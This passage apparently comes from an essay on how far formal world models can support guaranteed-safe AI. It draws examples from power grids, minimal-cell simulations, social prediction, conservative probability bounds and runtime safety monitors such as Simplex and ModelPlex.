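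They established this by comparing their faster, simplified calculations with detailed simulations, so it is a test result, not a proof of stability. The test system reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian blackout but isn't a model of the Spanish grid. To use the method there, operators would first need the protection settings of hundreds of plants, and someone would have to check that the equipment on site matched them.

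## Cells, where parts of the system are unknown

Somebody already understood most of the mechanisms that surprised grid engineers. Cell biologists have a harder problem because they can read a bacterium's complete genome and trust the physics and chemistry, but still don't know what some of the cell's parts do. A genome gives the sequence of each protein but not its function, how fast it works or which other molecules it interacts with.

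### The minimal bacterium

In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) built a bacterium with 473 genes, the smallest genome of any cell known to grow in a laboratory medium. They began with a natural bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, disrupted its genes to find out which it could live without, and left those out. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) reports that even in this cell, which should be the easiest to model, 149 of the genes had no specific known function, although the experiments had shown that the cell needs them. For 79 of these, biologists couldn't name even a broad category of function.

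By 2022, the number had fallen to 92 by JCVI's count, out of the 493 genes in JCVI-syn3A, a later strain with a few genes added back so that it divides normally. In the most recent attempt, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) compared the sequences and AI-predicted shapes of 56 proteins from the 2016 cell with those of known proteins. Databases had no useful information about any of the 56. The study found informative similarities for 16, but the resulting guesses about what these proteins do still need to be tested by experiment. It produced no guess for the other 40.

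Some of the guesses about what these proteins do raise further questions. One protein that the cell can't live without resembles a bacterial toxin, but all four of the amino acids that make the toxin work have changed, so it probably does something else. Another looks like a transporter that brings in sugars, or perhaps the components of DNA, but a different prediction method suggests that it brings in a vitamin.

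In a third case, a sensible inference failed. Many bacteria carry a toxin together with an antitoxin that counteracts it. The designers of the minimal cell had removed one such toxin, so its antitoxin should have become useless. But when researchers disrupted the antitoxin's gene, the cells grew less well. Mushegian and colleagues suspect that the antitoxin has a second function, which nobody has identified.

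### Assembling a whole-cell model

A whole-cell model is meant to represent everything a cell does from birth to division, and no single kind of mathematics suits all of it. A gene exists in one or two copies, so the timing of its transcription depends on chance, and modellers simulate it as a random process. Small molecules such as sugars are present in thousands, so equations for their average concentrations often suffice.

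*A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) presented the first such model, of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with one of the smallest natural genomes. The model had 28 submodels for processes such as metabolism and DNA replication. For each second of the cell's life, the program ran every submodel separately from the same starting state, then combined the results into the starting state for the next second. This works if the processes are roughly independent over such short times.

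*Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* (2015) describes 16 groups of shared variables that connected the submodels, including the count of each molecule and the positions of proteins on the DNA. Like assume-guarantee reasoning, the method covers only the connections that someone wrote down.

The model needed more than 1,900 parameters, which Karr and colleagues took from over 900 publications and describe as experimentally observed. But Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* that biologists have not measured everything a whole-cell model needs in any single bacterium. Modellers therefore also use data from other well-studied species. An enzyme's speed in one bacterium is a reasonable first guess for its speed in a related one, but the guess comes with no estimate of its error.

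To test the model, the team switched off its genes one at a time and checked whether the simulated cell survived. The results matched experiments on the real bacterium for 79% of genes. In one mismatch, the model predicted that a strain would die, but the real strain only grew slowly. Follow-up work suggested that a second gene could partly replace the missing one, which the model had not included.

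### *E. coli* and inconsistent data

*Escherichia coli* is far better studied, so its modellers had more measurements. *Simultaneous cross-evaluation of heterogeneous E. coli datasets via mechanistic simulation* (Macklin, Ahn-Horst and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that combines more than 19,000 parameters and covers 1,214 genes, about a quarter of the bacterium's total.

The numbers came from various research groups over several decades, and they did not fit together. The measured ribosomes, which build proteins, and the measured enzymes that read genes could not work fast enough for the cell to double as quickly as it does. A calculation with invented figures shows how such a conflict comes to light. If a cell must join a billion amino acids to make a second cell, and 20,000 ribosomes each join 10 a second, it needs

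1,000,000,000 ÷ (20,000 × 10) = 5,000 seconds,

or about 83 minutes. If real cells double in 45, at least one figure is wrong or the cell has help that the model leaves out. The calculation can't show which.

The team also found that the simulated cell survived even though some essential proteins were absent for part of its life. After reconciling the data, they correctly predicted how long several proteins take to break down. Ammann proposed this kind of consistency check for subjects such as epidemics, and here it led to discoveries. But the model still omitted three quarters of the genes.

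### The minimal cell in a computer

Thornburg and colleagues at the University of Illinois and JCVI then modeled JCVI-syn3A. Their 2022 model covered all 452 of the cell's proteins and more than 7,000 reactions. They had good data on the cell itself for some quantities but had to improvise for others.

| Quantity | Source |
|---|---|
| Cell shape and ribosome positions | Images of the minimal cell |
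| Most protein counts | Measurements on the minimal cell |
| Most reaction rates | Measurements on related organisms |
| Starting concentrations of small molecules | Mostly scaled from *E. coli* |
| Count of one sugar-splitting enzyme | Measured at 227, raised to 775 to match *E. coli* |
| Proteins behind several known reactions | Assumed to be among the uncharacterized ones |

The enzyme in the fifth row limits how fast the simulated cell can use sugar. The team raised the enzyme's count from 227 to 775 because the higher count agreed better with the known chemistry, but a different choice would have produced a different simulated cell.

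They simulated 207 cells, treating each as a well-stirred bag of molecules. In 33 of them, the cell stopped growing after it ran out of a molecule needed both to import sugar and to make energy carriers. The other 174 completed a cycle, doubling their surface in 97 minutes on average, compared with 105 for a real population. In the simulation, restoring an enzyme that the genome's designers had removed rescued the 33. Nobody had yet tried this in a living cell, so it was unclear whether real cells stall this way or whether the model lacked some control that prevents it. The team had left out the cell's few known regulatory proteins. A version that gave every large molecule a position in three dimensions covered only the first 20 minutes of the cycle, which Dickson took as a sign of how far off a simulated human body is.

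The model failed most clearly on DNA copying. The cell starts copying its circular chromosome at one point, the origin, and finishes at the opposite point, the terminus, so a growing population has more origins than termini. The team measured more than three origins per terminus, but the model could not produce more than two because it did not let a new round of copying begin before the last had finished.

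*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, March 2026) follows the cell in space through its whole cycle, including division, whereas earlier work covered 20 minutes. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, 2026) reports a doubling time nearly identical to the measured 105 minutes, and 1.28 origins per terminus compared with about 1.2 in experiments.

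The second result is less of an improvement than it seems, because the measured ratio it was compared with had changed from more than three to 1.2. The two measurements used different laboratory methods, and the cells may have been at different stages of growth. A modeller in 2022 who trusted the first measurement and widened her model until it allowed a ratio of three would have been fitting a number that later work did not reproduce.

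Even the 2026 model can't simulate what the unexplained genes do, because nobody knows. According to a summary by Particle News, it treats their products as inert spheres that take up space, although the real cell needs many of them to live. The simulated cell still grows and divides on schedule, so good agreement with the real cell doesn't prove that the model includes everything the cell needs. Either the missing functions don't affect the quantities the team compared, or other parts of the model make up for their absence.

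### A force that no molecule supplies

Before a cell divides, its two chromosomes must move apart. To make this happen in the 2026 simulation, the team had to add a force of about 12 piconewtons, and they did so openly. Maytin and colleagues call the force "fictitious" and set out to remove it.

The cell has protein complexes that pull DNA into loops. Maytin and colleagues varied the number of complexes, N, the speed at which they work, v, and the time they stay on the DNA, τ. For a chromosome of length L, they found that separation depends mainly on

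N × v × τ ÷ L,

which is roughly the share of the chromosome in loops. With 20 complexes that each pull in 500 DNA letters a second for 50 seconds, on a chromosome of 543,379 letters, this is 0.92. In general the chromosomes separated without the extra force when the value was above 1. There were two exceptions, since they also separated at 0.92 and in one case failed to at 1.29.

So the model may have included the right mechanism all along, but with the wrong numbers. But these simulations also needed an artificial step. The loops squeezed the DNA into a dense ball, while images of real cells show it spread throughout the interior, so the programmers repeatedly made the simulated DNA three times as thick, let it push itself apart, and then restored its normal width.

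Maytin and colleagues offer two explanations for why the step is necessary. The first is that they had too little computing power. For every two seconds of the cell's life, they could simulate only microseconds of the random motion that would loosen the DNA, so the known physics might be enough if a computer could run it for longer. The second is that the model lacks a physical component, perhaps the electrical repulsion between strands. A modeller who sees only the dense ball can't tell whether the cause is too little computing time or a missing force.

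*Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* (2026) supports the second explanation. It points out that two earlier models of the minimal cell's DNA left out electrical forces and most of the proteins inside the cell. Their builders had placed the ribosomes where images showed them and threaded the DNA through the remaining space. The DNA filled the whole cell, as it does in reality, but because the procedure guaranteed this, the match was not evidence that the models' physics was correct.

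### Models learned from data

A neural network might model a cell without anyone knowing what each protein does. Biologists can switch a gene on or off in living cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. If a network learns from enough of these experiments, its predictions will also reflect the effects of genes whose function is unknown, because the cells contained those genes. A hand-built model has no comparable way to include a function that nobody has found.

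Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models of this type in *Nature Methods* in 2025. In one of their datasets, scientists had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and of 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs. They were compared with a method that simply adds the effects of the two genes. If raising gene A lifts a third gene's activity by 3 units on a logarithmic scale and raising gene B lifts it by 1, this method predicts that raising both will lift it by 4. Every deep-learning model had a larger error than the additive method. The models were also no better at identifying pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum than a method that always predicts no change. For single genes absent from the training data, no model consistently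 did better than predicting the average effect of the genes in the training data.

How a model compares with a prediction of no change depends partly on the error measure. Suppose that only 5 of 1,000 genes change, each by 1 unit. Predicting no change at all gives a total squared error of 5. A model that is exactly right about those 5 genes but off by 0.1 on each of the other 995 has an error of about 10, though a biologist might well prefer it. The choice of error measure doesn't explain the failure to predict joint effects, which matter most for safety because nobody could work them out by testing one gene at a time.

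The comparison covers models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what newer ones can do. Even a network that won easily would not provide a guarantee. It would give a best estimate for cells like those in its training data, but a proof about a particular cell needs a bound that holds for that cell.

### Missing reactions

A cell modeller can represent some unknowns as ranges. If she doesn't know whether the cell has 227 or 775 copies of the sugar-splitting enzyme, she can allow every number from 227 to 775 and prove only what holds for all of them.

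She can't account for an undiscovered reaction this way, because the model has no number for her to widen. If she added every conceivable reaction and allowed each at any rate, she could prove almost nothing. The 2022 model tracks 148 small molecules, so there are 148 × 147 = 21,756 ways to turn one of them into another, and with all of them allowed at any rate, almost any behavior would be possible.

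Some limits hold however many of a cell's enzymes remain undiscovered, because enzymes rearrange atoms and don't create them. Thornburg and colleagues calculate that a small cell takes in 15,000 glucose molecules a second. Each has six carbon atoms, so 90,000 carbon atoms enter this way every second. Lactate, a common waste product, has three carbon atoms, so the cell can't on average turn that glucose into more than 30,000 lactate molecules a second.

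The figure of 15,000 is less certain, since it assumes one known entry route and an unidentified transporter could add to it. A biologist could resolve this uncertainty by measuring how fast glucose disappears from the liquid around the cells, which includes every route. By contrast, the paper's maximum of 45,000 energy-carrying ATP molecules a second depends on a list of reactions. The paper adds up the output of two, but the same model contains a third that makes a little more ATP.

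Limits of the first kind are reliable but often say little about what people care about, such as whether a cell will divide or a person fall ill. Ammann's proposal to rule out infection without simulating a body tries to get closer, by checking a single step that infection requires. If harm can't occur without that step, then

P(harm) ≤ P(step).

This bound is conservative in the proper sense, and it holds even if much about cells is unknown. But it depends on the claim that infection requires the step. If there is a 1% chance that the step isn't necessary, then showing that its probability is below one in a million gives a bound of about 1%. Lowering that bound requires evidence about how infections happen, not a more detailed model of the step.

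## Human institutions, which respond to being modelled

People often change what they do once a bank, a government or an app starts acting on a model of them, whereas a bacterium's chemistry stays the same when a biologist publishes a model of it. Human institutions also depend on terms like "reasonable excuse" and "good character", which someone has to interpret case by case. Even with years of detailed data, social scientists have struggled to predict what will happen to particular people.

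### Policies that undermine their own evidence

Suppose that unemployment in some country, in per cent, is always

5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

because firms hire more when prices rise faster than anyone expected. For decades, everyone expects 2% inflation. In the occasional year when it reaches 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. An economist with no data on expectations fits the formula

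6 − 0.5 × inflation,

which matches every year on record. It implies that the central bank can hold unemployment at 3% by keeping inflation at 6%. The bank tries this, people learn to expect 6%, and unemployment goes back to 5%.

The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the large economic models of his day had this weakness, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. The models' equations described how people had behaved under past policies, but people change their behaviour when the policy changes. More data from the same decades wouldn't have helped the economist in the example, because people's expectations didn't change during them. Lucas wanted models to start from what people want and what constrains them, which a new policy is less likely to change. Such models are an improvement, but the modeller still has to assume how people form expectations and may get it wrong.

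### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can by itself influence the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such a prediction performative. In the paper's notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when someone makes decisions with model θ. The model is performatively stable if no other model has a smaller average error on D(θ). Refitting it to the data it helped to produce then returns the same model.

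Imagine that 100 drivers go into town every morning, and an app forecasts how many will take a shortcut. If the forecast is p, the number who take it is

100 − bp,

or 0 if that is negative. Here b is the number of drivers put off by each car in the forecast. The forecast comes true if p = 100 − bp, so the self-confirming forecast is 100 ÷ (1 + b).

Suppose the app's developers don't know b and publish each day's count as the next day's forecast. If one forecast is too high by some amount, the next is too low by b times that amount. The forecasts therefore settle down only if b is below 1.

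| b | Self-confirming forecast | Forecasts on successive days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 42, 79, 60.5, 69.8, 65.1, and so on towards 66.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 42, 58, 42, 58, and so on for ever |
| 1.5 | 40 | 42, 37, 44.5, 33.3, 50.1, and eventually 0, 100, 0, 100 |

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the error measure, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error γ and β are equal, so in the example the condition is again b < 1. Otherwise refitting can fail to converge. The app's developers could get round this by moving only halfway from the old forecast to the new count. With b at 1.5, each error is then a quarter of the one before.

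Sometimes no forecast can come true. If all the drivers avoid the shortcut when the forecast is 50 or more and take it otherwise, every forecast is wrong.

A forecast that comes true may still be harmful. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose an applicant's chance of default is 4% plus half the bank's forecast. If the bank forecasts 8%, the chance of default is 8%, and the model will look accurate in the bank's records even though the forecast causes half of the defaults.

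The theory also assumes that using the same model always produces the same data. But drivers who notice that the app overreacts may start doing the opposite of what it suggests, and then b changes too.

### Rules with open texture

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" and thought it unavoidable, because legislators can't foresee every combination of circumstances and haven't decided what they would want in the ones they didn't foresee. The rain that fell through the tank's open hatch raised the water level whether or not an engineer had thought of it, but there may be no answer to whether the rule covers the toy car until a judge or a park keeper gives one.

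In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) found that much of a statute can still be formalized. They wrote rules of the form "A if B and C". Under one of them, a person acquires citizenship at birth if she was born in the United Kingdom, the Act was in force when she was born, and a parent was then a citizen or settled in the country. Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The full program had about 500 rules, and the team found less imprecision in the Act than they had expected.

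Some of the difficulties were technical. A child born outside marriage could become legitimate if the parents later married, so "is a parent of" had to become "is a parent of on a given date" throughout. An abandoned newborn counts as a citizen unless someone shows that the child doesn't qualify. If the parents turn up later and neither qualified, the program has to withdraw its conclusion. The Act doesn't provide for this, and its drafters don't seem to have thought of it.

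Other parts needed human judgement, and the program left them to people. It doesn't define "good character", so its answer may be that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Where a minister could extend a limit from twelve months to six years, the team wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another that applies only if the minister extends it. The team also pointed out that nobody can rigorously justify the program's rules, which they had found by trial and error. The institution was unusually easy to model because its rules were already in writing.

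Catala, a programming language developed at the French research institute Inria, is a current attempt to write law as code. Lawyers and programmers go through a statute together and put the code for each article next to its text. The language has a built-in way to express a general rule with exceptions, because much legislation is drafted that way. When its developers translated the rules for French family benefits, they found an error in the official software. Benefits suit this approach because they depend mostly on ages, incomes and dates. But they also depend on who has "effective and permanent" charge of a child, which an official may have to decide.

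### Predicting people's lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families at the time their children were 15. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave them 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The teams also saw the actual outcomes for half of the families. The organizers scored predictions for families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen, using

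R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

A score of 1 means the model predicts perfectly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than guessing the average. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best score for each outcome.

| Outcome | Best R² |
|---|---|
| Material hardship | 0.23 |
| Child's school grades | 0.19 |
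| Child's grit | 0.06 |
| Eviction | 0.05 |
| Parent's job training | 0.05 |
| Parent's layoff | 0.03 |

For school grades, this means the typical error was only 10% smaller than from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and nearly all of them made poor predictions for the same families. A better algorithm would therefore probably not have helped much with these data.

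Researchers later interviewed about 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. One girl had a predicted grade average of 3.06 but got 1.50. Her father had died and her mother had become depressed. Another girl, whose mother was involved in illegal activities, did much better than predicted. An elderly neighbour got her ready for school on many mornings, and the survey had no variable for that.

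These are predictions about individuals, and many safety claims concern averages, which are easier to predict. But social scientists can disagree about averages too. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams, all starting from the same survey data, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams gave separate answers for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23, and judged that the data couldn't test it in 12.

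"Reject" often meant only that a team had found no clear effect, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Still, a quarter of the estimated effects were significantly negative and about 17% were significantly positive. The organizers recorded 107 common choices in the teams' analyses, but these choices and the researchers' expertise and beliefs together explained only 5% of the variation in the estimates. If competent people can get such different results from one dataset, an audit by a single team of experts is weak evidence that a model of society is right.

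### Simulated participants

Several groups have tried using language models in place of survey participants. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to over 500 questions and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. They then repeated this with less information about each person. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the model's answer and the person's, expressed as a fraction of the scale.

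| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points better than random answers, which get 63%. The extra answers hardly improved accuracy over the demographic facts, though they helped a little in telling people apart. Long interviews may work better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study in which simulated people built from interviews predicted the real people's answers to a general social survey 83% as accurately as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The figure was 66% on economic games.

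Groups are easier to simulate than individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that language models came close to the real spread of survey answers when asked to estimate it directly, but at best matched simple statistical methods when predicting individuals' answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which tested 20 models on a wider range of tasks, found that general-purpose models tend to underestimate how much people differ. Underestimating these differences is a serious fault in a safety model, because the unusual responses are often the dangerous ones.

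A safety model also has to predict what people will do when something changes. Researchers have made progress on this. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had language models forecast 3,068 effects from 39 papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The forecasts were much more accurate than predicting no effect or the average effect in other papers.

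A model can imitate people's answers well and still be wrong about what would change them. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used LLMs to simulate 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate attitudes in 62 countries. The simulated answers were nearly as close to the real ones as those from ordinary regressions fitted to human data. But the LLM estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 percentage points, compared with 4 for the regressions. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine cases. Lucas made a similar complaint about models that fit the past.

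Li and Ji used small models from 2024 and 2025, so their figures may be out of date, but greater general ability doesn't seem to be enough. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), three frontier models made larger errors than a smaller model in estimating the size of effects in 15 new studies. A model trained specifically on experiments did better than the frontier models.

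For an AI system that acts among people, the most relevant forecast is how they will respond to its actions. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) examined 113 works on models of social behaviour and found only two that directly scored such forecasts against real people's responses.

### Markets designed around a theorem

One advantage institutions have over cells is that people can redesign them. Some matching markets, which assign students to schools or doctors to hospitals, use an algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each applicant ranks the programmes. The algorithm proposes each applicant to her first choice, and each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants move on to their next choice, where they may displace someone kept earlier. This continues until no proposals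 remain.

Suppose programmes X and Y have one place each. Ann and Ben both prefer X, and Carl prefers Y. X prefers Ben to Ann, so Ann moves on to Y, her second choice. Y prefers her to Carl, so it gives her the place he was holding. Ann lost nothing by trying X first. In the early 1980s, mathematicians and economists proved more generally that if applicants can list as many programmes as they like, no applicant can get a place she prefers by submitting a false ranking, whatever lists the others submit.

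An economist can therefore advise Ann to be honest without predicting what the other applicants will do. But applicants may not follow this advice. Suppose a programme offers the same place with or without a stipend, as separate entries on the list. An applicant who doubts that she is good enough for the stipend might rank the unfunded place first because she believes that asking for less improves her chances of getting in. It doesn't, and she loses the stipend if the programme would have given it to her.

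The theorem is still true, because it concerns what is best for applicants, not what they do. The algorithm also guarantees that no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to the matches they got, but only according to the lists they submitted. If applicants misreport their preferences, the guarantee may not hold for their real ones.

### Allowing people to do anything

Nondeterminism, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommended for modelling human behaviour, handles reactions to the model well. If a bridge on the shortcut can carry 100 cars, we can prove without knowing b that the 100 drivers can't overload it, whatever the app forecasts. If it can carry only 80, the proof fails, but the owner can install a barrier that closes after the eightieth car.

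It is harder to prove that people will get what they need. Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million, which they may withdraw at any time, but holds £20 million in cash and has lent out the rest. An engineer can prove that no account pays out more than its balance, because the bank's software enforces that, but not that everyone who asks for their money gets it the same day, since depositors may together ask for more than £20 million.

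She could assume that depositors never withdraw more than £15 million in a day, but that is another forecast about people. If a rumour spreads that the bank can pay only the first £20 million, every depositor has a good reason to hurry. Changing the bank works better. If the central bank promises to lend it up to £80 million at once, the claim holds for every pattern of withdrawals, and the engineer has to rely on one promise rather than thousands of depositors.

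The list of possible actions also has to be complete. The matching theorem covers any ranking an applicant might submit, but not a private deal between an applicant and a programme's director. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can let the possibilities depend on the agent's policy, though someone still has to choose them. Language models could suggest actions the engineers had overlooked, but a list built only from simulated people would probably be too short, given how much these models underestimate human variety.

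Open texture is a harder problem for this method. An engineer can model an official's judgement as a nondeterministic choice, much as Sergot and colleagues wrote separate rules for the minister's possible decisions. If a route to citizenship requires good character, she can let the official answer yes or no for each applicant and prove that nobody becomes a citizen by that route without a yes. But she can't prove that the official never turns away an applicant of good character, because the model defines good character only by the official's answer.

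## Are conservative bounds tight enough to use?

A modeller who worries that her assumptions exclude what the real system does can always widen them. The tank's engineer could assume an inflow of up to 12 litres a second instead of 5, or up to 50. A wider range is more likely to contain the pump's real rate, but it lets her prove less. At 50 litres a second, 500 litres arrive while the valve closes, so she has to start closing it when the tank is half full. If she allows for more than 100 litres a second, she can rule out an overflow only by never opening the valve. So people can agree that a wide enough model would include what the real system does, and still disagree about whether they can prove anything useful from it.

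### An objection and a bet

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, thinks that no conservative bound on an open system is tight enough to be useful. He turned down an offer to co-author the guaranteed safe AI proposal, and in a later online exchange he called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible. He argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also pointed out that biologists can't yet identify much of the RNA in the human body. A sound model of the body would have to allow for everything those molecules might do.

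Ammann replies, much as Dalrymple did about hurricanes, that a bound can be true without an exact prediction. She also concedes much of the objection by limiting the approach to fields that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate.

Hatfield-Dodds has bet $10,000 against $1,000 from one of the proposal's co-authors on a smaller question. He wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has designed a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it can't be picked and made at least three copies. If somebody has, lock-pickers get until the end of 2027 to defeat it. Even a successful lock wouldn't settle the argument about biology, because a lock is small and does one thing, but a failure would be discouraging.

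### How errors grow

Suppose a drone flies along a corridor, and write eₙ for its distance in metres from the planned path after n steps. It starts within 0.1 metres of the path. At each step the existing error grows by 10%, and a draught adds up to 0.1 more:

eₙ₊₁ ≤ 1.1eₙ + 0.1, so eₙ ≤ 1.1ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

The bound is about 1.9 metres after 10 steps and 128 metres after 50. If the walls are 2 metres from the path, the guarantee lasts for 10 steps. Making the starting error and the draughts ten times smaller extends the guarantee to only 30 steps.

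Now add a controller that halves the existing error at each step:

eₙ₊₁ ≤ 0.5eₙ + 0.1.

An error of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1, and the draught can raise it back to at most 0.2, so the bound never exceeds 0.2, however long the drone flies.

Systems that engineers build to damp errors are much easier to bound than systems that people only observe. An autopilot keeps correcting an aircraft's course, but a meteorologist can't push a storm back towards her forecast. She can only measure it again to reduce her uncertainty about where it is. The assumption that a system damps errors can also be wrong. In 1996, power swings grew in the western American grid even though they died out in the planners' model of it.

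The figure of 128 metres is for the case where every draught is as strong as possible and they all blow the same way. If the starting error and the draughts were independent and equally likely to take any value from −0.1 to 0.1, the standard deviation of the error after 50 steps would be about 16 metres. This figure is smaller because it depends on more assumptions, and it would be wrong in a steady wind.

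Some bounds are wide only because the calculation discards information. Steve Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but the simplest method treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Cutting the range of x into ten pieces and calculating each one separately narrows the answer to between −0.1 and 0.1. With 20 variables, however, cutting each range into ten pieces gives 10²⁰ combinations to calculate.

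Omohundro expects AI provers to find much tighter bounds with cleverer methods. They may well succeed for expressions such as x − x, but no prover can tighten the drone's 128-metre bound, because the drone really could end up there under those assumptions. For large neural networks, where even defenders of formal methods expect loose bounds, he proposes requiring the network to write a simpler controller and prove it safe.

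### Evidence that doesn't narrow the range

With sets of probabilities, observations sometimes widen bounds instead of tightening them. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analyzed this in a well-known 1993 paper. For example, someone tosses two fair coins that may influence each other in an unknown way. The second coin lands heads with probability exactly ½, but the probability p that both land heads can be anything from 0 to ½.

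- If the first coin lands heads, the probability of heads on the second becomes p ÷ ½ = 2p.
- If the first lands tails, it becomes (½ − p) ÷ ½ = 1 − 2p.

Both probabilities can be anything from 0 to 1. Whichever way the first coin landed, seeing it takes you from knowing the probability exactly to knowing nothing about it, an effect called dilation.

The same thing can happen to engineers. Suppose a part has a 26% chance of failing in a given month, its backup has a 10% chance, and nobody knows how the failures are related. An engineer who learns that the main part has failed can conclude only that the backup's chance of failing is between 0 and 38% (0.10 ÷ 0.26). If the main part had survived, the range would be 0 to 14%.

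Defenders of imprecise probability reply that the ignorance was there before the first toss. The exact ½ is the average of 2p and 1 − 2p, so p cancels out. After the first toss, only one of the two applies, so p matters again. Studying how the coins influence each other would narrow the range. A person can also avoid being misled by making a plan beforehand. If she plans to buy a £0.40 ticket that pays £1 if the second coin lands heads, and buys it whatever the first coin shows, she gains £0.10 on average under every distribution in the set. Infra-Bayesian updating preserves plans of this kind.

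Inertia is a different problem, where the range of probabilities never narrows. Suppose you know nothing about a coin, and think of each prior as a number of imaginary tosses. Someone whose prior is worth a million imaginary heads still gives heads a probability above 99.99% after seeing 50 heads and 50 tails. A set that represents total ignorance contains this prior, its mirror image for tails, and priors worth any larger number of imaginary tosses. The probability of heads therefore ranges from 0 to 1 however often you toss the coin.

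The usual reply is to leave out the most stubborn priors. Peter Walley proposed keeping only those worth a small fixed number of tosses, such as two. Before any tosses, the range is still 0 to 1. After h heads in n tosses, it runs from

h ÷ (n + 2) to (h + 2) ÷ (n + 2),

which for 50 heads in 100 is 49% to 51%. Likewise, 1,000 fillings of the tank without an overflow would put the probability of an overflow on the next at 0.2% or less. The method works, but no evidence supplies the number two. A modeller who refuses to assume anything can't learn anything either.

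### A simple backup

Engineers seldom try to bound everything a system could do. They restrict the conditions in which it operates and look only a short way ahead. The system then has to monitor those conditions. As Zou points out in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026), a self-driving car validated for clear weather has to detect when visibility gets worse and work out what that means for safety.

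The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which looks only a short way ahead. It pairs a sophisticated, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A small program lets the sophisticated controller act as long as the simple one could still take over safely. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a new primary flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747.

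In the tank, the backup only has to close the valve. With an inflow of at most 5 litres a second, closing it lets in at most 50 more litres. Suppose the switching program checks the level once a second. If the level is 945 litres or less, the sophisticated controller can do whatever it likes for another second, since the worst outcome is

945 + 5 + 50 = 1,000 litres.

Nobody has to understand how that controller works or predict what it will do over the next hour. Ammann cites a version of this design in reply to people who doubt that proofs can cover long periods.

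The calculation still uses the model's inflow and closing time. If the valve jams, the backup can't close it either.

### Checking the model while it runs

Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. However, the guarantee is conditional, and a monitor can check the condition. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from the observation that every model deviates from the real world, and shows how to derive a monitor from a verified model.

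The monitor takes two successive sets of measurements and asks whether any run of the model leads from one to the other. ModelPlex turns this question into an arithmetic test that a computer can evaluate quickly, and proves that the test is equivalent or stricter. For the tank, if the level was a litres a second ago and is b now, part of the test is

b ≤ a + 5.

As long as every test passes, the safety proof applies to the real system's behavior. If a test fails, a fallback takes over. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Simplex and ModelPlex both check the controller's decisions, but ModelPlex also checks the rest of the model, and its monitors are themselves proved correct.

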